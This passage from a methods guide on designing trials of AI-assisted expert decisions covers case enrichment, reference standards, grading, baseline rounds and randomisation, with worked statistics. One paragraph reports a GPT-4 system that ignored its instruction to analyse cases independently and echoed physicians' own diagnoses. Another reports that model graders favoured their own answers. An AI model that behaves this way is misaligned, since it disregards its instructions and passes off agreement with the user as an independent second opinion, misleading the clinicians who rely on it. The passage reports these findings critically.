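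The result might differ for another judge. This one already agreed with most of the recommendations without seeing them and was more lenient than they were, so the scores had little room to help. A judge who jailed far more people might have improved by following the recommendations, while one who followed them blindly would have imposed all the unnecessary bail they called for. A null result from one judge also can't show whether a tool is useless or is useful but was used badly. The hospital study of blood clots found that radiologists differ widely in how far they defer to the same AI, and there is no obvious reason why judges should be more alike.

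Adding more cases per judge does not remove the uncertainty about the average judge. Suppose, for illustration, that the effect of the scores varies from judge to judge with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A trial could follow one judge through a million hearings and measure the effect on that judge almost exactly, but its estimate for the average judge would still have a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The trial also could not measure how much the effect varies between judges, because that requires at least two judges.

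## Choosing the cases and the right answers

The simplest way to build a case set is to take consecutive cases, meaning every patient who meets the entry criteria from a given date until the set is full. Experts then see the usual mix of sick and healthy patients and of easy and hard cases. The US regulator, the FDA, accepts this method in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its non-binding guidance for software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images. Hand-picked cases are riskier because they may not resemble the patients for whom the hospital will use the AI, or may leave out whole groups, such as people with mild disease.

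Using consecutive cases is impractical when a disease is rare. If 1% of patients have it, researchers need about 6,000 X-rays to get the 60 diseased ones in the invented trial. So they usually enrich the set, which means raising the share of cases with the disease.

Enrichment makes positive calls look far more reliable than they would be in practice. Suppose radiologists have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If half of 1,000 patients have the disease, the radiologists correctly flag 400 and wrongly flag 50, so 89% of their positive calls are right (400 of 450). If only 1% have it, they correctly flag 8 and wrongly flag 99, so about 7% of their positive calls are right (8 of 107). Researchers who know the real prevalence can correct for this with the same arithmetic, provided enrichment hasn't also changed how the radiologists read the cases.

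Researchers can also fill the set with unusually hard cases, which the FDA calls a stress test. The FDA encourages stress tests because they need fewer cases, but warns that they can exaggerate the benefit if the software helps most on hard cases. It advises against choosing cases based on how the software performs on them, since the share of AI errors in the set can determine whether assistance seems to help or harm.

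*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a trial in which 13 family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, based on 40 deliberately difficult cases. In about half of the consultations, chosen at random, an AI listened and suggested diagnoses. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses per consultation. After adjustment, these included a correct one in 62.3% of consultations without the AI and 74.6% with it. With the AI, the share rose by 43.9 percentage points on the hardest quarter of cases and fell by 7.7 points on the easiest quarter.

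That pattern is plausible, but the method would produce some of it even if the AI helped equally on every case. Cusacovich and colleagues defined a hard case as one that the unaided doctors in the same trial got wrong, and each case had only about three unaided consultations. If doctors were right 65% of the time without the AI and 75% with it on every case, unaided doctors would by chance fail all three times on about 4% of cases and succeed all three times on about 27%. The AI would then seem to raise accuracy by 75 points on the cases with three failures and lower it by 25 points on those with three successes. The trial could have avoided this problem by having a separate group of doctors rate the difficulty of the cases.

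### How experts read an enriched set

Radiologists report more disease when they expect more of it. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of a screening service over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancers at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session and missed 12%. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the lower miss rate may not be due to the higher prevalence alone, because the radiologists also knew that no patient's care depended on their laboratory readings.

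*Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis* (Gallas, 2022) describes VIPER, a study that kept every reading in the laboratory and varied the share of cancers from 11% to 29% to 50%. As the share rose, radiologists became more willing to report cancer, so they found more cancers and raised more false alarms. Their ROC curves were nearly identical, which means they got no better at recognising cancer.

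This is a reason to compare AUCs in an enriched trial, though doing so does not guarantee the right answer. VIPER compared digital with film mammograms and found no difference in AUC, whatever the prevalence. The far larger screening trial that supplied the images had found AUCs of 0.78 for digital and 0.68 for film.

The shift can do harm even though it affects both assisted and unaided readings, as Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) show in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. They took 758 mammograms from a Swedish screening programme, half from women with cancer, and had three radiologists read them without AI and, six weeks later, with it. They also compared these readings with the original screening decisions.

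| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy in this set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening, no AI | 61% | 98% | 79.8% |
| Enriched study, no AI | 81% | 67% | 74.1% |
| Enriched study, with AI | 75% | 86% | 80.5% |

The AI appears to raise accuracy by 6.4 points within the study, but the gain is only 0.7 points when compared with the original screening decisions. An earlier study had set the AI's threshold for flagging a mammogram to match the average radiologist's specificity in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. The enriched set had made the radiologists less cautious about flagging mammograms, and the AI seems to have partly reversed this. The comparison with the original screening is rough, because different radiologists made those decisions and had access to the women's histories. Even so, much of the apparent benefit may come from the AI undoing an effect of the experiment.

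It is less clear whether experts do better or worse overall in a laboratory. *The "laboratory" effect*, a 2008 study, found that nine radiologists performed better and varied less from one another in the clinic than when they read the same mammograms in a laboratory. In *Screening Mammography*, Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) found reasonable agreement between ten readers' clinical reports and their test readings, with somewhat higher scores in the tests. They suggest that readers in earlier studies did better in the clinic because they had images or computer aids there that the laboratory lacked.

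### Deciding which answers are right

A biopsy is strong evidence, but doctors order one mainly when they already suspect disease. Suppose that 100 women in a screening programme have cancer, radiologists flag 80 of them, and only flagged women get a biopsy. If researchers count everyone else as healthy, the radiologists appear to have found every cancer. If an AI spots 10 of the 20 missed cancers, those 10 are counted as false alarms. This resembles the selective labels problem in the bail trial, where the judge's decision hid the outcome.

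Following up the patients who had no biopsy reduces the error. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used a cancer registry to count every woman diagnosed within two years of her mammogram. But a long follow-up also picks up cancers that were too small to see, or not yet there, when the radiologist read the image. Soh and colleagues had no follow-up for most of their normal cases and counted a cancer as missed only if another reader caught it, so they recorded patients as healthy if every reader missed their cancer.

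When no test can settle a case, researchers often ask a panel of experts and take the majority view. If three radiologists are each right on 80% of the X-rays and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right on 89.6%. An AI that is right on 95% would agree with the panel on only 85.6%. The trial would count every disagreement as an error by the AI, even though the AI is usually right when it disagrees. Real panels are probably worse than this calculation suggests, because radiologists tend to misread the same images.

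Panel members also need to work without seeing the AI's output. Suppose that the panel in the invented trial sees it and wrongly adopts the AI's answer on 6 of the 18 X-rays that the AI gets wrong. The AI's score rises from 85% to 90%. The unaided radiologists' score falls from 75% to 72.5%, because they were mostly right on those six. The assisted radiologists' score falls only from 80.5% to 80%, because those who copied the AI's mistakes are now marked correct. The measured benefit grows from 5.5 to 7.5 points, even though the radiologists' readings haven't changed.

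FDA tells developers not to use the same clinicians as panel members and as readers in the study. It also asks how many panel members there were, what qualifications they had, what instructions and patient information they received, and how the developer resolved their disagreements. The confidence interval should reflect any uncertainty about the right answer. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that in April 2026 FDA refused to exempt several kinds of radiology AI from review before sale, partly because a method of setting the reference standard for one use may not suit another.

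Disputed cases can determine the result of a trial. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 secondary-school students judge 50 knee X-rays for arthritis with and without an AI. Measured against the images' original public labels, accuracy rose from 60.4% without the AI to 65.3% with it, a statistically significant gain. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images again without seeing the labels or the AI's answers, and placed 23 of the 50 in a doubtful grade between healthy and diseased. On the other 27 images, accuracy measured against the panel's grades was 78.4% without the AI and 80.8% with it, and the main analysis found no significant difference.

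The panel's grades don't establish that the original labels were wrong, because its members agreed only slightly better than chance on the exact grade. On the 27 clear images, scoring against the original labels showed no significant gain either. Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 doubtful images, where the AI, trained on labels from the same collection, moved students' grades towards the way that collection grades borderline knees.

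Dropping the doubtful images also made the task easier. It left 21 diseased knees and 6 healthy ones, so anyone who always answered "diseased" would score 77.8%. Baltay and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with all 50 images, counting the doubtful ones first as healthy and then as diseased, and found no significant benefit either way. The participants were students, not experts, but a trial with radiologists could have the same problem.

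### Grading written answers

Many trials with physicians ask them to write a diagnosis and explain their reasoning. Graders then mark the answers against a rubric, a list of points that earn credit. This still requires judgement, so graders can disagree. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians who marked the same answers agreed 95% of the time on one set of cases but only 67% on another, which had a 19-point rubric.

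Rubrics can also reward guessing. When Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the first 40 words or so of each of the four cases scored on the 19-point rubric, it earned at least 80% of the points on every case. An AI could therefore raise a physician's score by supplying a plausible list of possibilities, even if the physician understands the patient no better.

Graders who know which answers had AI help may mark them according to what they expect. Cusacovich and colleagues had three doctors grade the submitted diagnoses without showing them which trial group each came from, and their grades agreed closely. Blinding is harder with long answers, because text copied from a language model may be recognisable.

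Researchers increasingly use language models as graders, and the models can work well on narrow tasks. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 performed tasks such as extracting diagnoses from text and finding their place in a list with at least 95% precision, as judged by a clinician. Grading the quality of answers is harder. On the 19-point rubric, Buckley and colleagues found that Gemini matched the physicians' scores 68% of the time, but Claude and GPT-5 did so only 28% to 30% of the time. The models' average marks for the same answers ranged from 57% to 74%.

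A grader that is equally harsh on everyone does little damage to a trial, because the harshness largely cancels when researchers subtract one arm's scores from the other's. A grader that favours AI-written text does much more damage, because such text will appear mainly in the assisted experts' answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions and rank all the answers with authorship hidden. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by 1.22 positions on average. A rubric did not remove this preference. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference in their tests, so it may depend on the task or the models.

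The sensible precaution is to have physicians mark a sample from both arms and check that the model's marks agree with theirs equally well in each arm. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking every criterion separately, because a model may judge completeness well but safety badly.

### Cases that someone has seen before

If a case and its answer were online when developers trained a language model, the model may have memorised the diagnosis. It will then give better advice in the trial than it would on a new patient. Buckley and colleagues guarded against this by using journal cases published after the models' training data ended, and other cases that had never appeared online. Cusacovich and colleagues took their cases from a published library. Their AI received only the conversation, not the original text, but a model could still match a distinctive set of symptoms to the published case.

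A system can gradually adapt to a test set that is used repeatedly, because developers who see the results tend to keep changes that raise the score, including changes that help only on those cases. The FDA discourages retesting a retrained system on old cases. Developers who reuse cases should draw them at random from a growing collection, limit how often they use each one, recruit new readers, log every access, and show the software's builders only summary results. They should also report performance on old and new cases separately. If the system does much better on the old ones, it has probably adapted to them.

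### Choosing the score

Trials in working practice can follow patients' health, but in other trials researchers have to choose how to score the decisions. Accuracy is the simplest score, but it can hide a large change. For example, a different AI might make the radiologists in the invented trial more likely to report disease.

| | Unaided | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients found, of 60 | 42 (70%) | 48 (80%) |
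| Healthy patients cleared, of 60 | 48 (80%) | 42 (70%) |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Cost, if a miss counts as five false alarms | 102 | 78 |

Sensitivity rises by 10 points, specificity falls by 10, and accuracy stays the same. Weighting the errors by their harm makes the AI look useful, because it prevents six misses and adds only six false alarms. However, among 10,000 patients with a prevalence of 1%, it would prevent 10 misses and add 990 false alarms. The weighted total of errors would rise from 2,130 to 3,070, and the AI would be worth having only if a miss were at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Researchers therefore need to calculate this total at the prevalence experts will meet in practice.

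The FDA recommends a measure based on the ROC curve as part of the main analysis, with sensitivity and specificity alongside it. Sensitivity and specificity should come from an actual decision, such as whether to recall the patient, while the curve should come from a separate rating. Gallas advises against asking radiologists for probabilities, since an ROC curve needs only a ranking of the cases.

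The accuracy of a stated probability matters when someone will act on the number itself. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. An expert who says 90% scores 0.01 if the patient has the disease and 0.81 if not. Experts get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

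Probability estimates can have a perfect AUC but a poor Brier score. Suppose a radiologist gives every diseased patient a 90% chance of disease and every healthy patient an 80% chance. The AUC is 1, but if half the patients have the disease, the Brier score is 0.325, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

Researchers should choose the score before they see the results, as the FDA recommends. Cusacovich and colleagues had chosen to count a consultation as correct if any of the three diagnoses was right, and found a gain of 12.3 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). When only the doctor's first diagnosis counted, the gain was 9.2 points (−1.0 to 20.1), which could have been due to chance.

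Time is also worth measuring, because an AI that leaves accuracy unchanged may still save work or add to it. The doctors in that trial took 10.7% longer with the AI. In the Swedish mammogram study, the average reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds with the AI, but this included only the time radiologists took to decide whether to flag the image, not the time to write up the findings. The radiologists had also read the same images six weeks earlier, and they found 23 fewer cancers with the AI.

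## Rounds without AI as a baseline

Experts differ in skill, and in a small trial those differences can be almost as large as the AI's effect, which is 5.5 points in the invented trial. Suppose that trial has 12 radiologists with the AI and 12 without, and that their true unaided accuracy has a mean of 75% and a standard deviation of 8 points. Random assignment favours neither arm, but in about one trial in three the arms' average unaided accuracy would differ by more than 3.3 points.

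A baseline round, in which everyone first works without AI, measures each expert's skill. Researchers can use the scores to form similar arms, for instance by pairing radiologists with close scores and tossing a coin to decide which of the two uses AI. They can also adjust for differences in skill in the analysis. *Bias, precision and statistical power of analysis of covariance* reports a general consensus that the analysis should adjust for important differences however researchers formed the arms.

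### Adjusting for the baseline score

The usual method is analysis of covariance, or ANCOVA, which fits this equation to the experts' scores:

later score = *a* + *b* × baseline score + *τ* × *Z* + error

*Z* is 1 for experts in the AI arm and 0 for the others, so *τ* is the estimated effect of the AI. The slope *b* is how many more points an expert is predicted to score in the later round for each extra point at baseline. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* points out that two simpler analyses are special cases of this equation. Comparing only the later scores fixes *b* at 0, and comparing the experts' gains fixes it at 1. ANCOVA instead estimates *b* from the data.

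Comparing only the later scores and comparing the arms' gains both mislead when the arms differ at baseline by chance. Suppose AI assistance raises scores by 5.5 points, but the AI arm scores 3 points lower in a baseline round of 20 X-rays. Scores on so few X-rays depend heavily on luck, and only about 1.2 of the 3 points reflect a real difference in skill. On average, the AI arm will then lead by only 4.3 points in the later round, while its gain will be 7.3 points larger than the other arm's. ANCOVA adds back the 1.2 points and gets 5.5. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* shows the same two errors in an acupuncture trial.

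ANCOVA also makes the estimate more precise. If *ρ* is the correlation between baseline and later scores within an arm, the baseline accounts for a share *ρ*² of the variance between experts, and this much remains:

remaining variance = (1 − *ρ*²) × variance of the later scores

With 20 X-rays at baseline and 100 afterwards, the correlation in the example would be about 0.57, so the adjustment removes about a third of the variance. *A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance* (Borm, Fransen and Lemmens, 2007) shows how to plan a trial around this analysis. *A Rule of Thumb for the Power Gain due to Covariate Adjustment* (2023) gives the proportional gain in power as roughly *ρ*²/2 for a trial that would otherwise have 80% power. Comparing gains from baseline is less efficient. If both rounds are equally variable, it leaves 2(1 − *ρ*) times the unadjusted variance, which is worse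 than ignoring the baseline whenever the correlation is below 0.5.

The baseline round uses cases that could have gone into the comparison, but it can still make the estimate of the AI's effect more precise. If all 120 X-rays went into the comparison, the standard error of that estimate would be about 3.6 points. Moving 20 of them to a baseline round lowers it to 3.0, and moving 40 lowers it to 2.9. Moving 60 brings no further improvement. These figures hold if all the X-rays are equally hard and the AI helps every radiologist equally.

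### Why a rise from baseline is not the effect of AI

Even with a baseline score for every expert, a trial needs an unaided arm to separate the AI's effect from other changes between rounds. Suppose all 24 radiologists did a round without the AI and then a round with it. Practice at the task and familiarity with the software would raise their scores in the second round, while fatigue would lower them. If the AI adds 5.5 points and practice adds 2, scores rise by 7.5 points, and the whole rise is credited to the AI. If fatigue instead lowers scores by 5.5 points, the AI appears to have no effect.

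Regression to the mean is a further problem when researchers single out experts by their baseline scores. Suppose radiologists' true accuracy averages 75%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and one radiologist gets 11 of 20 X-rays right, or 55%. True skill has a variance of 8² = 64, and luck on 20 X-rays adds about 91, so differences in skill make up 64/155, or 41%, of the variance in baseline scores. We should therefore expect only 41% of the radiologist's 20-point shortfall, about 8 points, to be real, which puts expected true accuracy at about 67%. On the next 20 X-rays, the radiologist will on average appear to gain 12 points without AI. A colleague who got 19 right will on average appear to lose 12.

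These movements cancel out in the average over all the radiologists, so regression to the mean does not bias the overall rise. But if the researchers used the baseline round both to identify the weakest experts and to measure their gains, it biases any claim that AI helps those experts most.

In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 58 volunteers from a citizen-science project to judge from videos whether blood vessels in mouse brains were flowing or blocked. Everyone did a practice round and a baseline round without AI, then a practice round and a final round with a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. They randomised only which kinds of error the AI made. Overall accuracy rose from 66% at baseline to 73% in the final round. They also sorted the volunteers into three groups by their baseline scores.

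| Group | First practice round, no AI | Baseline round, no AI | Final round, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (16 people) | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| Middle (33 people) | 68% | 68% | 74% |
| High (9 people) | 83% | 88% | 88% |

Volunteers with lower baseline scores tended to gain more, with a correlation of −0.59 between baseline score and gain. Much of such a correlation can arise without AI. If the radiologists in the example did two unaided rounds of 40 X-rays each, the same number of cases as in the volunteers' baseline and final rounds, luck alone would produce a correlation of about −0.46.

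The first practice round offers a rough check on luck in the baseline scores, because that luck could not have affected it. The low group was almost as weak in practice as at baseline, so bad luck probably explains only about 2 points of its 16-point gain. The high group did worse in practice than at baseline, which suggests that its 88% at baseline was partly good luck and that the AI may have helped it a little. But the practice round had only 20 videos, and the volunteers were still warming up. The check also can't rule out later learning, because the volunteers saw the right answers to another 40 videos before the final round. Inkpen and colleagues found no significant change between the two unaided rounds or between the two assisted ones, which is some evidence against a large practice effect, but nobody did the later rounds without AI.

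Adding an arm that continues without AI separates the AI's effect from those of practice, fatigue and regression to the mean, because these affect both arms equally. This arm would also let researchers test whether AI really helps weaker experts more, by comparing weak experts who got the AI with equally weak ones who did not.

A comparison arm can also reveal an effect when the treated arm shows no change. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants used an AI that sometimes withheld its advice, while others received advice continuously. Among experts whose own first answer was wrong, acceptance of the advice stayed steady with the abstaining AI but fell over time with continuous advice, so the effect of abstention was visible only by comparing the two arms.

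### Studies that always put the unaided round first

A study can use random assignment and still leave the order of conditions fixed. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), five cardiologists from one US hospital read 200 heart ultrasounds, half of them from patients with a severely narrowed aortic valve. For each cardiologist, a computer randomly chose 100 scans to read with the AI in the first session and 100 to read without it. After a four-week gap, the cardiologists read all 200 again with the halves swapped.

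Which scans each cardiologist read with the AI in each session was therefore random, but the reading order in the first session was not. All five first read their 100 unaided scans, before they knew about the AI or the purpose of the study. They then received the study protocol and training on the AI, and read the other 100 with its help. The published methods don't include the order for the second session.

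The average AUC was 0.865 without the AI and 0.883 with it, a difference of 0.018 (95% confidence interval −0.001 to 0.037). Average reading time fell from 5.97 to 4.53 minutes. Every cardiologist read every scan both ways, so the AI readings can't have involved easier patients. But half of the unaided readings came at the start, when the cardiologists were new to the study's reporting form. If this added one minute to each of those readings, it would explain 0.5 of the 1.44 minutes saved. Practice could also have raised the AUC with the AI, so the small gain in accuracy may be an overestimate. Comparing readings within the second session alone would help, since by then all five cardiologists had used both the form and the AI.

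Chen and Bo (2025), in *AI-driven early detection of severe influenza in Jiangsu, China*, plan a study in which all clinicians first judge a set of influenza cases without AI, then judge the same cases four weeks later with an AI's risk scores. The cases appear in a new random order the second time. The gap and the reshuffling should make it harder to remember individual patients, but clinicians may still improve with practice, for example by treating influenza during those four weeks. The next phase of the plan avoids this problem by randomly assigning clinicians to work with or without the AI.

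In *From Overload to Convergence* (2026), Parmar and Silpasuwanchai defend putting the unassisted rounds first for everyone. In their study, 32 people who were not professional negotiators bargained over the terms of a flat rental with GPT-4 as the landlord. They negotiated four times without help and then four times with a display that estimated which terms the landlord would accept. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai argue that this fixed order is more rigorous than the usual practice of varying it, because people who have learned strategy from the display can't go back to negotiating as if they had never seen it. They add that people usually encounter a basic system before an advanced one.

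This is a good reason not to give anyone the display first, but the first block could still have affected the second, since everyone had by then negotiated four times with the same landlord. The study checked for learning and fatigue by comparing different orders of the easy and hard negotiations within a block, and found no effect on the results. This check could not detect an advantage of the second block over the first, because everyone got the display in the second block. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai list possible effects of learning or fatigue on the results as a limitation.

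The results give some evidence that the display itself helped, and not just practice. With seven issues to negotiate, agreements came 12.4 payoff units closer to the best achievable trade-offs when people had the display, but with one issue they came only 0.09 units closer. Practice alone would not explain this difference if it helped equally in every negotiation. However, practice might help more in complicated negotiations, and there may have been little to improve with a single issue. If half of the participants had done the second block without the display, the study could have separated the effect of the display from that of practice, and nobody would have had to negotiate without the display after learning from it.

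Researchers can also scatter the unaided cases among the assisted ones. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians made treatment decisions for four to six difficult patients and saw AI advice on all but one, chosen at random. They chose an optimal treatment in 106 of the 225 unaided decisions (47.1%). Practice and fatigue should affect such a baseline about as much as they affect the assisted decisions. But one case gives very little information about a physician's skill, so it is nearly useless for adjustment, and physicians who have already seen the AI's advice on other patients may think differently about the unaided one.

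### Answering before seeing the AI

Researchers can also record a baseline for every case. The expert gives an answer, sees the AI's, and then keeps or revises their first answer. Researchers can then count how often advice corrects a mistake and how often it causes one, which average accuracy can't show.

In the experiment with 16 questions described earlier, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 64.3% of the time. Those who had been right resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time and gave up their correct answer in the remaining cases.

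By contrast, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports that clinicians rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's suggestion. The two findings may be compatible. In the kidney trial, unaided clinicians were right on 37.2% of cases and the model alone on 77.1%. If their mistakes were unrelated, a clinician would be right and the model wrong on only about 9% of cases, so changes from right to wrong would be rare even if clinicians often accepted the model's wrong answers.

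For numerical answers, such as a probability of disease, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a radiologist first puts the chance of disease at 40%, the AI says 80% and the radiologist settles on 50%, the radiologist has moved 10 of the 40 points towards the advice, which gives a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the advice, and 1 means the expert adopted it. The measure becomes unreliable when the first answer is close to the advice. A radiologist who starts at 78%, sees 80% and ends at 84% has a weight of 3, and if the first answer equals the advice, the weight is undefined. Researchers should state in advance how they will treat such cases.

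A high weight on the AI's advice isn't necessarily good. If the expert's and the AI's errors are independent and equally large on average, the best weight is 0.5. It rises to two-thirds if the AI's errors have half the variance of the expert's, and falls below 0.5 if the AI is less accurate than the expert.

Answering before they see the AI's advice can also change how experts use it. Once they have committed to an answer, they may look for reasons to keep it or may not want to redo the work. Experts who see the AI's answer at the start may instead anchor on it and adjust too little.

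*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared eleven veterinary radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start with eight who gave their own answers before seeing it. Both groups checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. The researchers balanced the groups for experience but do not describe the assignment as random.

| | AI shown from the start | Answer first |
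|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

The AI's mistakes seem to have misled the radiologists who answered first somewhat less, but these radiologists also seem to have gained less from its correct advice, though the differences in accuracy are small for groups of this size. The evidence for anchoring is stronger. The AI flagged a finding once its confidence reached 60%. At that threshold, the chance that a radiologist reported the finding jumped by 24 percentage points when radiologists saw the AI's output from the start, and by 11 points when they had answered first.

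The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's findings changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. Comparing first and final answers in this group alone may show that the AI has almost no influence on radiologists who have already committed to an answer, but it is a poor guide to the AI's influence in a clinic where its findings appear with the image.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, made a similar comparison with 70 physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered before seeing it scored 82%, a difference of 3.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts a doctor would act on, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

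The trial's unaided score of 75% comes from the first answers of physicians who had not yet seen the AI's analysis of the case. Everett and colleagues compare it with both final scores. The rise from 75% to 82% is a change in the same physicians' answers, and it includes the benefit of a second look. The 75% and 85% scores come from physicians randomly assigned to different arms, and neither involves a required second look. The gap between them is therefore closer to the effect of having the AI from the start, although the physicians who answered first had already used the AI on their earlier cases.

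Answering first also appears to have changed the AI's advice. Physicians in that arm pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The model had instructions to analyse the patient independently before considering the physician's view, but it apparently did not. In a sample of 29 cases from each arm, the model's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received them. When it had not, its list included all three diagnoses from a matched physician in only 3%. The model's agreement with physicians who answered first was therefore partly a repetition of their own answers, not a fully independent second opinion.

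Other experiments have had conflicting results on which procedure is better. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reviews studies in which answering first reduced reliance on wrong advice, one in which accuracy did not differ, and others in which experts who answered first relied less on the AI even though it was more accurate than they were. How the AI presents its advice may also matter. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), answering first did not protect people from wrong advice when the AI explained why its suggestion was better than their own answer. The researchers suggest that these explanations made the advice more persuasive.

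A trial should therefore use the procedure that experts will follow in practice. If a hospital will show the AI's answer together with the X-ray, the trial should do the same and take its unaided answers from separate readings. If radiologists will have to record an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, the trial should require that too, and include a group that reconsiders its answers without the AI. If the radiologists in the example scored 75% at first, 76.5% after reconsidering alone and 80.5% after reconsidering with the AI, the AI would account for 4 points of the 5.5-point improvement and reconsidering for the other 1.5.

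## Assigning AI and control conditions at random

Researchers can randomise experts, individual cases or whole sites, and they must decide exactly what each arm receives. Both choices affect how to interpret the measured difference between arms.

### Experts, cases or sites

If the researchers in the invented trial randomise experts, a computer picks 12 of the 24 radiologists to read all 120 X-rays with the AI, and the other 12 read them without it. This is a parallel design, in which every expert stays in one condition. The unaided radiologists never see the AI, so they can't learn from it. However, differences in skill between the two groups add to the uncertainty. With the spread of skill assumed earlier, the standard error of the AI's estimated effect is about 3.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval around a gain of 5.5 points would include zero.

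If the researchers randomise single readings instead, every radiologist reads about 60 X-rays with the AI and 60 without it. Differences in skill largely cancel out, because each radiologist contributes to both arms. The standard error falls to about 1.6 points, provided the AI helps all radiologists equally. A parallel trial would need about 126 radiologists to be as precise. But radiologists switch between conditions throughout the trial, so seeing the AI's output on one X-ray may change how they read the next one unaided.

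Cusacovich and colleagues randomised individual cases in their trial with simulated patients. Each of the 13 doctors held 20 consultations, and each consultation had a 50% chance of including the AI. The trial did not force equal numbers, and the AI was present in 140 consultations and absent in 120. One doctor had it in 15 of 20 consultations and another in only 7. With 13 doctors, there is a 42% chance that random assignment gives at least one of them a split of 15 to 5 or more uneven.

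The statistical model adjusted for differences between doctors and between cases, which raised the estimated gain from 10 points to 12.3. When the researchers left out each doctor in turn, the estimate ranged from 9.2 to 14.3 points. They could have avoided the imbalance between doctors by giving each doctor ten assisted and ten unaided consultations in random order.

Randomising sites puts everyone at a hospital or clinic in the same condition, which stops assisted experts from passing on what they learn from the AI to unaided colleagues. Cusacovich and colleagues accepted no more than one doctor per clinic for the same reason. But a trial with few sites is weak, however many experts work at each. Suppose the 24 radiologists work in six hospitals, three of which get the AI. Those three can be chosen in only 20 ways. Even if they had the three highest scores, chance alone would put the top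 three hospitals in the same arm in 2 of the 20 draws, or 10% of the time. Trials in working practice can also randomise individual clinicians, as one in Kenya did.

### Keeping small arms alike

If a computer picks 12 of the 24 radiologists at random for the AI arm, there is a 59% chance that at least three of the four best end up in the same arm. Stratified randomisation prevents this. The researchers rank the radiologists by their scores in the baseline round and divide the list into six groups of four. Within each group, the computer randomly assigns two radiologists to the AI arm and two to the control arm.

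Baseline scores are partly luck, so stratifying by them will still leave the arms somewhat different in true skill. With a simple random draw, the gap between the arms' average true skill has a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Stratifying by scores on 20 X-rays lowers this to about 2.5 points at best, and using 40 X-rays lowers it to about 2.1.

Stratifying helps only if the researchers choose a characteristic that predicts performance. In the first trial of GPT-4 by Goh and colleagues, which used stratified randomisation, each arm had 13 attending physicians and 12 residents, who are still in specialist training. But career stage was a poor predictor of performance, since the median score in the control arm was 75% for attendings and 74% for residents. The arms differed more in experience with AI. Nine of the 25 physicians in the GPT-4 arm had been using language models more than once a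 month, compared with 12 of the 25 in the control arm.

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners of human uplift studies, which are trials of how much AI improves people's performance. Some practitioners stratify participants by previous experience with AI, and others train all participants first. Their advice comes from 16 studies of language models, with a median of 110 participants. The most common subject was biology, including biological risks, so much of the advice concerns settings unlike a clinic or a court.

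The people who enrol experts must not know the next assignment. Otherwise, a recruiter who wants the AI to do well could delay enrolling a weak radiologist until the next place is in the control arm. Assigning experts in groups of four as they arrive, two to each arm, makes the next assignment easier to predict. The first three assignments always determine the fourth, and the first two determine the third if they are the same. A recruiter who remembers the earlier assignments would therefore know a third of all assignments in advance, on average. Researchers can prevent this by enrolling everyone before the draw, which ranking by baseline score requires anyway, or by having a central computer reveal each assignment only after the expert has joined.

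Concealing the next assignment is different from blinding, which keeps people unaware of the condition they are in. Researchers can blind the graders but usually not the experts, who can see whether they have an AI. The practitioners warned that the results may therefore partly reflect what participants expect AI to do.

### What the AI arm receives

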